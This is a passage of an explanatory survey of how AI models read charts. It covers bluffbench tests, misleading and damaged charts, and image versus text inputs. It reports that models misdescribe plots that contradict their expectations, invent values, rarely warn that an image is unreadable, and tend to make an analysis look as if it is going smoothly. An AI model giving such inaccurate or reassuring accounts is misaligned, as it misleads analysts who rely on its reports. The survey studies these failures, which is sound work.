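| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
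| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

If the test still had 11 datasets and three repeats, the best result rose from 3 to 24 correct answers out of 33. That change is too large to be luck, but the 6-point gap between the last two models is only two answers.

The 73% score probably understates Claude Fable 5's ability. Anthropic's service passes requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when a safety filter flags them as being about certain subjects, including biology. According to Posit, this happened with almost all the samples that Fable 5 failed. Posit still calls a score in the 70s "meaningfully sub-human", because it expects any data scientist to score close to 100%. That expectation is a reasonable guess for a reversed slope, not a measured result.

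Posit gives two reasons to be cautious about the rise. First, Bluffbench and the articles about it have been public since November 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, and a model that recognises the test might look harder for a trick than it would in ordinary work. Second, the test is artificial, because the model has one tool, no system prompt by default and a single clear request, and it describes the plot immediately. A real agent may have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions and draw the plot after hundreds of exchanges.

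The software around the model, called the harness, also affects the result. Posit's agent, Posit Assistant, scored higher on the intuitive samples than the minimal harness did when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the two scored about the same. Posit Assistant's instructions strongly emphasize correctness, but the comparison doesn't show which instructions helped.

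### Subtle faults in realistic sessions

To make the test harder, Posit first tried the original trick in longer, more realistic conversations. To the team's surprise, it no longer fooled current models. The team then told the model to make an obvious change to the data and secretly undid that change in the plot. A model that relied on its expectations should have described the change it had just made, but the models reliably reported that the plot looked unaltered. These results make it less likely that the higher bluffbench scores came only from memorising the test.

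Posit's bluffbench2 benchmark, released in July 2026, does not give the model a strong false expectation. Posit built it from faults that occur in real data, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns, mixed units or a badly joined table. The model works in a typical coding harness and first makes a few unrelated plots and tables. The user then asks for a plot of the faulty data without mentioning that anything is wrong.

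In one sample, the user asks for a plot of body mass index against cholesterol. Most of the points form an irregular cloud, but about 30 lie exactly on a straight line because someone used a formula to fill in cholesterol values missing from one study site. An analyst who noticed the line could remove those values before they affected the results.

A model gets a full point if it mentions the fault unprompted, and half a point if it mentions it only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?" The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%, so each could have noticed between 16% of the faults, if it mentioned them all unprompted, and 32%, if it mentioned them all only after a question. No OpenAI model scored above 10%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

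Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, now think that the main limit is vision. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about 50 points on the line, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently mentioned them. If models tended to omit faults they saw, they should have omitted the obvious ones too, so Altman and Couch infer that the models don't see the fainter ones.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. A model could detect a faint line of points and treat it as too minor to mention. The follow-up question makes this less likely, but it is so general that a model can answer it by describing the main trend. A better test would be to show only the image in a new conversation and ask whether any points lie exactly on a line. If the model says no, it probably can't see them, whereas a yes would mean that it left them out earlier because of attention or judgement. Altman and Couch say that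 the benchmark also brings out the models' tendency to make an analysis look as if it is going smoothly.

Models also made some faults harder to find by sometimes adding an unrequested fitted trend line to the plot. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each noticed about a quarter of the faults in plots without such a line. In plots with one, Claude Fable 5 noticed none and Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed less than a tenth. In the cholesterol plot, a fitted line could cover the suspicious points. But the models chose when to add a line and may have done so more often on the harder samples, so the line may not explain the whole difference.

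People also miss faults when a plot hides them. Correll, Li and colleagues (2023) showed participants sets of 20 charts and asked them to find the one with flawed data, in which a fifth of the values were identical. Participants found it 35% of the time with smoothed density curves and 85% of the time with plots of faint, overlapping dots, compared with 5% for guessing. Unlike the models in bluffbench2, these participants knew there was a fault. Posit has published no human score for bluffbench2, so it isn't clear how far 16% is below what an analyst would score in the same session.

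### Belief, vision or both

Bluffbench and bluffbench2 test different things, so their explanations for the errors can both be correct. Models may misreport a reversed slope because it contradicts a strong expectation, even though it is easy to see. Thirty aligned points contradict no particular expectation, but models may miss them because they are hard to see. Neither test measures how often each cause leads to errors on ordinary charts.

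Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, give a partial answer. (Their benchmark is unrelated to *Chartography*.) They took 440 questions about charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum, and redrew each chart ten times with different data. The question stayed the same wherever possible, but the correct answer was recalculated from the new data. For each question that a model had answered correctly on the original chart, they checked whether it gave the new correct answer, repeated its old one or made a different mistake. The averages for nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were:

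| Source of the chart | New correct answer | Old answer repeated | Different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

On CharXiv and ChartMuseum, about 22% of the errors repeated the original chart's answer, so memory of that chart can't explain most of the errors. It may not explain all the repeated answers either, since a model can misread the new chart and arrive at the old answer by chance. But a general expectation could lead to a different wrong answer, so expectations could account for more than 22% of the errors.

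The models' explanations for their repeated answers do suggest that they relied partly on memory. Jiang and colleagues had another language model rate, from 0 to 100, how much each explanation reused claims about the original chart. Explanations for repeated answers averaged between 86 and 89 for the three models, compared with between 58 and 66 for other wrong answers. Given two versions of a chart showing how people spend their time at different ages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named watching television as the longest-lasting "time waster" in both, although this was no longer true in the second. Its explanation for the second version fit the original chart better.

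Models also tend to give the expected answer when they read images other than plots. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models counting questions about them. Average accuracy was 17%. Removing the backgrounds raised it by 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had prompted the usual answer. Accuracy also rose with more reasoning, to about 40%, but fell with further reasoning.

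Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, looked for a cause inside open-weight models. They gave a model a text with a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked a question whose answer in the text differed from the one the model remembered. The question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. In most cases where results for names and pictures differed clearly, the model relied more on memory when it saw a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time for a named building and 83% for a pictured one. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap.

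Paraselli and colleagues found a likely reason by blocking parts of the models. When the subject appears by name, the model connects it to the text early, which suppresses the layers that retrieve facts from memory. The model takes longer to identify a subject in a picture, so the suppression comes too late. With plots, a similar delay might lead the model to recall the usual trend from the words "horsepower" and "miles per gallon" before it has processed the plotted one. But the experiment didn't test this, and plots reverse its setup by putting the new information in the image and the familiar names in the text.

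Better vision may also not be enough to catch the kinds of faults in bluffbench2. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (August 2026) reports that models can find some faults within a single column of data but remain unreliable when a fault involves several columns, the structure of the table or a comparison with outside information. Swapped columns and bad joins are among these harder faults. Dividing the work among several agents made the process easier to follow but didn't consistently improve the repairs.

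Someone who gets a wrong description of their own plot can redraw it to help find the cause. For example, if the electricity chart showed Brook's consumption falling and a model described it as rising, they could show the model the same lines with neutral names. This should be done in a new conversation, because the earlier messages could reveal what the data represent. A correct description of the neutral version would suggest that the model's expectations caused the error, while another wrong one would suggest that it has trouble reading the lines.

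## Handling misleading and damaged charts

Some charts plot the data accurately but mislead because an axis starts above zero, runs backwards or is stretched. These charts still contain the information needed for a correct answer. Some of that information may be missing from a damaged chart, whose image is blurred, covered or noisy.

### How a truncated axis exaggerates a difference

Suppose a bar chart compares the electricity use of Ashby (31 GWh) and Brook (36 GWh) in 2020. If the axis starts at zero, Brook's bar is 36/31, or 1.16, times as long as Ashby's, which matches the ratio of the values. If the axis starts at 30, the chart shows only the part of each bar above 30. Brook's bar is then 6 units long and Ashby's is 1 unit, so a 16% difference looks like a sixfold one. For an axis that starts at b, the ratio of the lengths is

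(36 − b) / (31 − b)

| Axis starts at | Ratio of bar lengths | Ratio of values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 1.16 |

Values on a truncated axis remain readable, because the formula for converting a position into a value uses two ticks and doesn't assume that the axis starts at zero. Truncation can even make them easier to read. On an axis 1,000 pixels long, 1 GWh takes up 20 pixels if the axis runs from 0 to 50 GWh, but 100 pixels if it runs from 30 to 40 GWh.

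A reader who compares lengths without checking the axis can misread a chart. On a truncated axis, this comparison gives the right order but the wrong ratio. On an inverted axis, with zero at the top, even the order is wrong, because Brook's larger value appears lower on the page and rising consumption slopes downward. Stretching a chart changes how steep a line looks, but not its direction or values.

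### Resisting a misleading chart unasked

People who ask about a chart usually don't suspect that it is misleading. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and Moens (2025) found that models' average accuracy on questions about misleading charts was no better than random guessing, although the same models did well on ordinary charts.

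In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error comes from the misleading design. They drew 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but the second had one misleading change. They asked ten models the same neutral question about both charts, such as how to describe a line's overall trend. The seven possible answers were ordered, for example from a strong decrease to a strong increase.

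For each pair, the researchers counted how many steps each answer was from the correct one and subtracted the ordinary chart's error from the misleading chart's. If the correct answer is option 3 and a model picks option 4 on the ordinary chart and option 6 on the misleading one, the errors are 1 and 3, and the difference is 2. The average difference is the model's Deception Score:

| Model | All eight designs | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | Stretched or squashed chart |
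|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Inverted axes reduced accuracy by far the most. GPT-4o's average error was 1.97 steps. Mistaking a moderate increase for a moderate decrease adds 4 steps of error, so a model that reversed about half of such trends would have a similar average. The two Gemini models mostly avoided this mistake, and truncated axes barely affected them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

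A model can get a low Deception Score without reading the axis. The smallest Qwen model scored exactly 0 on truncated axes, apparently because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair, and those answers could have been equally wrong. The study also left out the largest models of 2026, so it can't show whether they still reverse trends on inverted axes.

### Answering from a table or a redrawn chart

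Tonglet and colleagues compared six remedies that don't require retraining the model. Two of them helped, by up to 19.6 percentage points:

- Table-based answering: a vision-language model extracts the data from the chart as a table, and a text-only language model answers from the table without seeing the chart.
- Redrawing: the extracted data go into a new chart, and the model answers from that one.

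Putting a misleading chart's data in a table or redrawing the chart removes the misleading design and keeps the numbers. A table that lists 31 and 36 has no bar lengths to compare, and a redrawn chart can start its axis at zero. But both remedies require the model to extract the values correctly. If it reads an inverted axis as a normal one, the table will contain the wrong values and the redrawn chart will repeat them.

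Mahbub and colleagues tried a variant in which one model writes a structured description of the chart, including its values, axis ranges and scales, and a second model answers using both that description and the original image. The instructions contain no warning that the chart may be misleading, although the description's optional field for "visual warnings" is a small hint.

This cut GPT-4o's Deception Score from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. GPT-4o still scored 1.35 on inverted axes, so it probably kept reversing many trends. Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse, and Qwen3-VL-32B's score on truncated axes doubled to 0.30.

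One study compared Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro on 50 misleading charts. In one case, Flash described the axis as inverted but answered as if it weren't. In another, it recognised that the axis was truncated but extracted the wrong value for one country. Pro answered correctly in both cases.

Tonglet and colleagues looked for remedies that would preserve accuracy on ordinary charts, but extraction can still introduce errors when there is no misleading design to remove. The Deception Score can't measure this loss of accuracy, because it falls both when a model improves on misleading charts and when it gets worse on ordinary ones. With the added description, GPT-4o's score for misleading map colours fell from 0.41 to −0.07, which means it did slightly worse on the ordinary maps than on the misleading ones.

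For a single chart, a person can ask the model where the axis starts, which way it runs and what the two values are, then calculate the ratio separately. This avoids the kind of error Flash made when it identified the inversion but didn't account for it. If the values are printed on the chart, the person can quickly check the model's readings against them.

### Detecting a misleading chart when asked

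A model can read a misleading chart correctly without noticing the misleading design, by reading the axis ticks. It can also identify the design and still give the wrong answer, as Flash did. Tests that ask a model to find faults therefore measure a different ability from reading the chart correctly. Finding faults matters to someone checking charts for publication. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) notes that misleading charts often deceive people as well as models.

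*Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?* (Alexander, Nanda et al., 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on charts from tweets. The models detected misleading charts with moderate accuracy without guidance, and did considerably better when the prompt defined the possible faults. Adding worked examples helped most with faulty reasoning, such as a conclusion the data don't support, but the definitions alone worked better for faulty designs.

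Newer models read ordinary charts far better than older ones but still struggle to name a chart's faults. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on another version of the VLAT with new data. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 91% and Gemini 3 Flash 94%, and each beat the human average on 47 of the 53 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, partly because the grading program marked some of its correct answers wrong when it explained its choice instead of giving only the single letter requested.

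The researchers then showed the models 2,855 misleading charts from a benchmark that Chen, Song and colleagues, in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, had introduced. They also included 285 charts from which they had removed the fault. The prompt defined every type of fault and told the models to return an empty list if they found none. Dividing the number of wrongly named faults by the number of charts gives the rate of false alarms:

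| Model | False alarms per misleading chart | False alarms per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Correcting a chart didn't reduce the false alarms, so a model listing a fault is weak evidence that the chart has it. Some of the complaints may be reasonable, since the most common one, that the chart or its elements were too small, is partly a matter of taste. Claude named the right fault and nothing else more often than the other two models, despite scoring lowest on the VLAT. The study has no human score for comparison.

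In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 with charts, half of them misleading. In one condition, the prompt didn't indicate whether the chart was misleading, and the models' explanations of what might mislead a reader were similar in meaning for misleading and honest charts. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't show that the chart is misleading.

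Some of these tweets also show the limits of extracting a table. In one group, people argued about lockdowns using charts that compared COVID-19 trends across countries, often including Sweden. Most models identified the choice of countries and dates as the problem. A table extracted from such a chart, or a redrawn version of it, would contain the same selection.

### How far blur, noise and stains reduce accuracy

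Extracting the data into a table also works poorly when the image is damaged, because a model may guess the missing values. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 15 kinds of disturbance. Ten alter the image, for example with blur, ink bleeding, shadows, speckles or a shift that pushes part of the chart out of the frame. The other five alter the question with typos or changed words.

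The researchers set three levels of damage by showing charts to 42 people, starting with the most severe version and moving to milder ones until each person could read the chart. By the easy level, at least 90% of the participants had answered correctly. The most participants first succeeded at the middle level. The hard level was the most severe at which anyone succeeded, so it is near the limit of what people can read.

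The models then answered ChartQA questions, scored by relaxed accuracy:

| Model | Clean image | Easy | Middle | Hard | Clean image, worst question errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 75.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 38.7% | 69.1% |
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 77.9% | 57.5% | 28.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% | 61.4% |
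| ChartInstruct | 66.6% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 16.6% | 30.5% |

Mild damage lowered the scores of the general-purpose models in the table by 2 to 4 percentage points, and hard damage lowered them by 27 to 46. GPT-4o lost the least at the hard level, but it started from a low score. The grader compared answers as text, which can penalise a model for a long but correct reply. ChartInstruct, a model specialised in charts, lost 28 points even at the easy level.

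Speckles generally hurt accuracy most and fading least. But only about 2% of the ChartQA questions depended on colour, so the result for fading is weak evidence of how fading affects line charts. In the human study, three quarters of participants couldn't correctly read one faded line chart on which a green and a purple line overlapped. A model would face the same difficulty with a faded photocopy of the Ashby and Brook chart if only colour distinguished the lines.

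Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 complex charts. Each question listed five statements about a chart, and the model had to find the false one. The researchers damaged each chart in ten ways at two levels of severity. In a separate test, they covered up to 7% of the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the severe level, with the number of times a model asked for a better image or mentioned the poor quality in parentheses:

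| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| Random noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Important parts covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |

The table leaves out three kinds of damage for which the study prints identical severe-level results for Claude and Gemini, including the number of warnings. This may be a copying error. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the drops from blur are much larger, up to 38 points for Gemini and 31 for Claude.

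The location of the damage also matters. Covering labels and other important parts lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points, while covering a random block of similar size lowered Gemini's by only 1 point. A small stain over a tick label or legend can therefore do more harm than a larger one over empty space.

Neither study includes GPT-5 or any later model, so their percentages are out of date as estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may read mildly damaged charts more accurately, but no model can read a number that is missing from the image.

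### Invented answers and missing warnings

The models rarely warned that they couldn't read a chart. Across the ten kinds of severe damage, GPT-4o gave 432 wrong answers out of 1,000 but mentioned poor image quality only 42 times, always for blur. When part of a chart was covered, models often answered from the visible part without mentioning that the rest was hidden. Shin and colleagues report that the models' explanations included invented values, reversed trends and confused labels, and that damage made these errors more frequent.

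Moured and colleagues saw similar behaviour when a shifted image cut off the part of the chart that contained the answer. The models invented a plausible value, guessed by arithmetic or answered from general knowledge. When the researchers replaced the charts with completely black images, Qwen2.5-VL still got about 12% of the questions right.

One of those questions asked for the missing number in the sequence 24, blank, 32, 33, 42. Most models guessed between 28 and 30, which all counted as correct under the 5% rule because the answer was 29. Another asked for the major cause of death in the United States, and models often correctly answered heart disease. Some of the correct answers about badly damaged charts are therefore probably guesses too. Answering from general knowledge resembles an expectation error, except that nothing in the image contradicts the expectation.

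An automatic quality check can catch some bad images before they reach a model. Shin and colleagues tested ARNIQA, an existing tool that scores image quality, and found that its average score fell as each kind of damage got worse. But the score didn't match the drop in the models' accuracy. Images with severe JPEG compression and images with severe motion blur both averaged about 0.20, but the compression lowered Claude's accuracy by 1 point and the blur lowered it by 31. A single cut-off would treat the two alike, so each kind of damage may need its own cut-off.

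Someone with a single damaged chart can ask the same question in a new conversation with a blank image. If the model gives the same answer, it may not have used the chart. A different answer shows only that the image had some influence, so a person still has to check that the relevant ticks, labels and marks are visible.

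## Choosing between an image, the numbers and a text conversion

Turning a misleading chart into a table can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't follow that models work better from text than from images. Studies of this question compare different things, and three cases are easy to confuse:

- Raw numbers: someone has the data and decides whether to give the model the numbers or a plot of them.
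- Transcription: someone has only an image, and a model converts it into text before answering.
- Exact source text: someone has the text behind a figure, such as its spreadsheet, its plotting code or a diagram's list of connections.

Raw numbers and source text are exact, but a transcription can contain reading errors. Studies of raw numbers mostly test models on patterns across many values, while studies of source text test them on particular facts. For the electricity chart, the source text is a table of 20 yearly values, while the raw numbers might be half-hourly meter readings, 17,520 a year for each town.

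### Plots against raw numbers

Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024), in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, gave four models the same data either as a plot or as text. In five of the eight tasks, which used artificial data, the models had to name a type of function, say whether two lines were positively or negatively correlated, count clusters, and in two tasks match a curve to the graph of its slope. The other three used recordings from phones and wearable devices, for example to detect falls. The models did better with plots in 38 of the 42 comparisons, which included repeats of some tasks with solved examples in the prompt.

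The table shows how much higher the two larger models scored with plots, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of function | +0.46 | +0.04 |
| Judge the correlation of two lines | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| Match a curve to its slope | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Match a curve to its slope, harder version | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Detect falls, ten solved examples | +0.50 | +0.40 |
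| Recognise activities, five solved examples | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Judge whether training load is rising | – | +0.07 |

Three of the four exceptions are the zero and the two negative numbers in the table. They come from the slope tasks, in which a model has to connect the shape of one curve with the values of another. In the fourth, Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 0.08 lower with plots when judging training load. Each of those questions used only about 30 daily values, and Daswani and colleagues had not expected a plot to help with so few.

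The result was less uniform than the count of 38 makes it look. On the artificial data, plots did clearly better in 17 of the 24 comparisons, text did clearly better in one, and the differences in the other six could have been due to chance. The researchers could not run the same test on the real recordings, although the plots' advantage in detecting falls was large.

Plots were also cheaper for long recordings. One activity question with its solved examples took nearly 128,000 tokens as text and cost $0.32, while the same material as 50 images cost $0.032. To fit the text within the GPT models' limit, the researchers had to drop some readings. The text may therefore have contained less detail than the plots, which would exaggerate the plots' advantage. But anyone fitting a long recording into a limited prompt would also have to drop readings.

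*KairosVL* (2026) reports similar trouble with commercial models. A few hours of readings, taken every half minute, used too many tokens as text, whereas an image used only about 1,500 and could cover a longer period. When given text, the models often copied out large amounts of data, sometimes until they reached their output limit. They were more accurate with the image in every scenario tested.

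### Giving a model both the plot and the numbers

Plots show patterns and numbers give exact values, so supplying both might be the safest choice. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested this in 12,000 trials with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each synthetic dataset contained two to five clusters, a curve that rises and then falls, or a single outlier. The models received the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, a wrong plot or the correct plot, or the correct plot alone. They then had to describe the data without being told what to look for.

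The correct plot helped on all three kinds of data, generally most when the pattern was subtle. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to give the right number with the plot as without it, and Claude at least 1.7 times. A blank image didn't help, so the gain came from the plot's content.

Adding numbers to a correct plot made little difference to counting clusters. It generally helped or did no harm with finding an outlier, which requires picking out a specific value, but it sometimes made the curves that rise and then fall harder to identify. When only 5 of the 20 points lay beyond the peak, Claude identified the curve 3.7 times as often from the plot alone as from the plot and numbers together.

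Part of that drop may have occurred because adding the numbers led Claude to write less about the curve's shape, even if it could still see the curve. Models given only the numbers tended to report averages, ranges and other summary statistics, while models given only the plot gave short answers about the main pattern. The test also counted a description of a curve as correct only if it contained a word such as "parabola", "quadratic" or "concave", and rejected "curved" and "nonlinear". A direct question about the shape might have reduced the drop.

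The correct plot could also mislead Claude. When only three points lay beyond the peak, Claude described the data as logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91% of its answers when it had the plot, and in 25% when it had only the numbers. These words describe curves that level off, which is roughly what the data looked like.

Wrong plots reduced accuracy the most. In the cluster task, the wrong plot showed a single cluster, and both models tended to answer two regardless of how many clusters the numbers contained. They pointed out the mismatch between the plot and the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials, though the prompt didn't ask them to check for one. If someone corrects a dataset but forgets to redraw the plot, a model given both could answer wrongly and is unlikely to point out that the plot is out of date.

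### Newer models and sparse measurements

These results come from models released before mid-2025. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, the models sorted 142 objects into five classes from their light curves, which record how brightness changes over time. In another, they sorted 168 objects into three classes from their brightness at different wavelengths.

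| Input | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves, plot | 61.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Light curves, table | 74.6% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Light curves, table with shuffled times | 68.3% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Brightness by wavelength, plot | 57.7% | 38.1% | 35.1% |
| Brightness by wavelength, table | 51.8% | 57.7% | 25.6% |

All three models classified light curves better from a table than from a plot, by 13 to 23 percentage points. Even the shuffled table beat the plot, so the advantage didn't depend entirely on the order of the measurements. The plots probably did worse because telescopes observe each object only now and then. If a star brightens and dims many times between observations, its plot looks like random scatter.

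The results for brightness by wavelength are weaker evidence. Half of the objects were ordinary galaxies, so a model could score 50% by answering "galaxy" every time. Several scores are close to or below 50%, and Gemini got only about ten more objects right with the plot. GPT-5.2 did much better with the table, which counts against Ren and colleagues' suggestion that plots help with smooth profiles.

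A plot's resolution can also determine whether a model scores higher with the image or with text. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) gave models heart recordings as plots or text. GPT-4o scored 40.1% with text and 41.6% with plots at the default 50 dots per inch. With plots at 25 dots per inch, its score fell to 31.0%, below the text score, and at 100 it rose to 44.2%.

The layout of the numbers matters too. *LLaTiSA* (2026) gives a specially trained model two images, a plot and a table that numbers each value. It reports fewer invented numbers than when a model receives the series as a plain list, and attributes the improvement to the row numbers. Someone who pastes meter readings into a prompt should therefore put the date and time beside each one, so that the model doesn't have to count entries to find the right value.

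### What a transcribed table leaves out

When only an image of a plot is available, any text version has to be made from the image. *DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) makes this a separate step, called chart-to-table conversion or derendering. A small model, trained on about 500,000 charts paired with their data, writes a table row by row, with vertical bars between the cells. A language model then uses the table to answer questions.

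At the time, converting a chart to a table and answering from the table worked better than answering from the image on questions that required more reasoning. On ChartQA's human-written questions, the table method scored 67.6%, while the best earlier model scored 38.2%. But on PlotQA, a benchmark of computer-generated charts and questions, the table method scored 66.6% and the earlier model scored 91.5%. Liu and colleagues say this is because the earlier model had trained on thousands of PlotQA's formulaic questions, and because many of those questions ask about colours, shapes or directions, which the tables did not record.

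One ChartQA question shows the effect of this loss. Two language models had to use a table to determine whether the average of the "identity theft" bars, which was 33, exceeded the highest value of the gray bar. The table did not show which bars were gray. One model used the highest light blue value, 26, and answered yes, which happened to be correct. The other took 79 as the highest gray value and answered no. Neither response mentioned the missing information.

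A table of the electricity chart could likewise list both towns' consumption for every year without recording which line is dashed, where the legend is, or whether the axis starts at zero. A person could add a column for line style, but only if they anticipated that the question might need it.

Even a table that contains all the right numbers can be wrong. Suppose the correct values are 31 GWh for Ashby and 36 for Brook, and a model swaps them. An older scoring method compared only the two sets of numbers, so it would give this table 100%. Liu and colleagues introduced a stricter method that also compares the row and column labels. It gives each value a credit of

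credit = (1 − label error) × (1 − |extracted value − true value| / |true value|)

and sets the credit to zero if an error exceeds a chosen limit. In the swapped table, the labels are correct and the values are off by 16% and 14%. If the limit is higher than that, the table still gets about 85%, although it names the wrong town as the larger consumer. A high extraction score therefore doesn't guarantee correct comparisons.

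General-purpose models have since caught up with the specialised DePlot. *PlotPick* (2026) compared several of them with DePlot on PlotQA, one of the sources of DePlot's training data. Only two Mistral models scored below DePlot on any type of chart, and only one of their six shortfalls was statistically significant. However, the scoring compared the answer key with whichever extracted series matched it best, so a model could assign every value to the wrong series and still score 100%. GPT-4V also did poorly at converting line charts without printed values to tables, so a person should check such tables against the image before using them.

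### Exact text against transcribed text

Researchers need a figure's exact source text to measure how much a transcription loses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the source text for 240 flowcharts in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*. They asked 720 questions, such as which boxes come directly after a given box or how many steps separate two boxes. Qwen3.5-122B answered from the image, from the exact source text, or from its own transcription, which it made without knowing the question.

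| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Exact source text | 87% |
| Image | 27–29% |
| Transcription | 23% |

The result for the image is a range because 11 answers are missing. Badly formatted transcriptions caused little of the loss in accuracy. Retries raised the number with a valid format from 196 to 238 out of 240, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points. The gap between source text and transcription grew with flowchart size, from 39 points for flowcharts with up to 10 boxes to 85 points for those with 21 to 40.

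The comparison puts the image at a disadvantage because the correct answer to 124 questions was the label "connectedTo", which appeared in the source text but not in the picture. The model got 123 of these right from the source text and none from the image or transcription. Without those questions, the scores would be about 85% for the source text, 33–35% for the image and 28% for the transcription. The gap is still large, but some of it may come from formatting, because the source text and the transcription listed the connections differently.

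Zhang and colleagues got a different result on 541 generated diagrams of computer programs and logic circuits. After they retried the invalid transcriptions, the model answered nearly all questions correctly from the transcriptions, about as well as from the images. On a third set, of 200 flowcharts, the model scored between 68% and 71% whether it was given the image, the transcription or the source text. Transcription can therefore work well for some diagrams and badly for others that look equally simple.

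A single error in the text can change the model's answer. When one connection that a question depended on was removed, reversed or redirected, the model gave the original answer at most 3.5% of the time. When the same kinds of change were made elsewhere in the text, it did so 92–94% of the time. The model had no image to check the text against, so it could not detect the error.

Ai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-to-Vision*, tested replacing images with text and providing both together. Each of their 300 questions required information from at least two diagrams, such as flowcharts, mind maps or route maps. Another model graded Qwen3.5-27B's answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3.5-27B's average score for understanding the diagrams was 4.08 with images, 3.72 with a list of the diagrams' items and connections instead, and 3.71 with a transcription of all their printed words. It scored 1.51 without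 any diagram or text, so the text kept much of the useful information.

Adding the list of connections to the images changed the score only from 4.08 to 4.07. For these questions, the text apparently gave the model nothing that it couldn't get from the images, and it left out features such as symbols and the routes that lines took. But the averages don't show how often the format made no difference. Text alone scored the same as the images on 171 questions, worse on 93 and better on 36.

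Both studies concern diagrams, not data plots. To read a flowchart, a model has to work out which boxes a line connects, but it doesn't have to estimate values from an axis. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misread the electricity chart.

For data charts, the closest test is in *RECODE* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about 200 charts with 75% accuracy from the image, 93% from the exact code that drew them, and 94% from both. This is consistent with GPT-4V's large improvement when it received a chart's data. However, the 200 charts were imitations of CharXiv originals. Gemini wrote code to imitate each original, and the researchers redrew the charts from that code and corrected the answers to match. Because Gemini had written the code itself, it may have found the code unusually easy to use.

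### How much a conversion can lose

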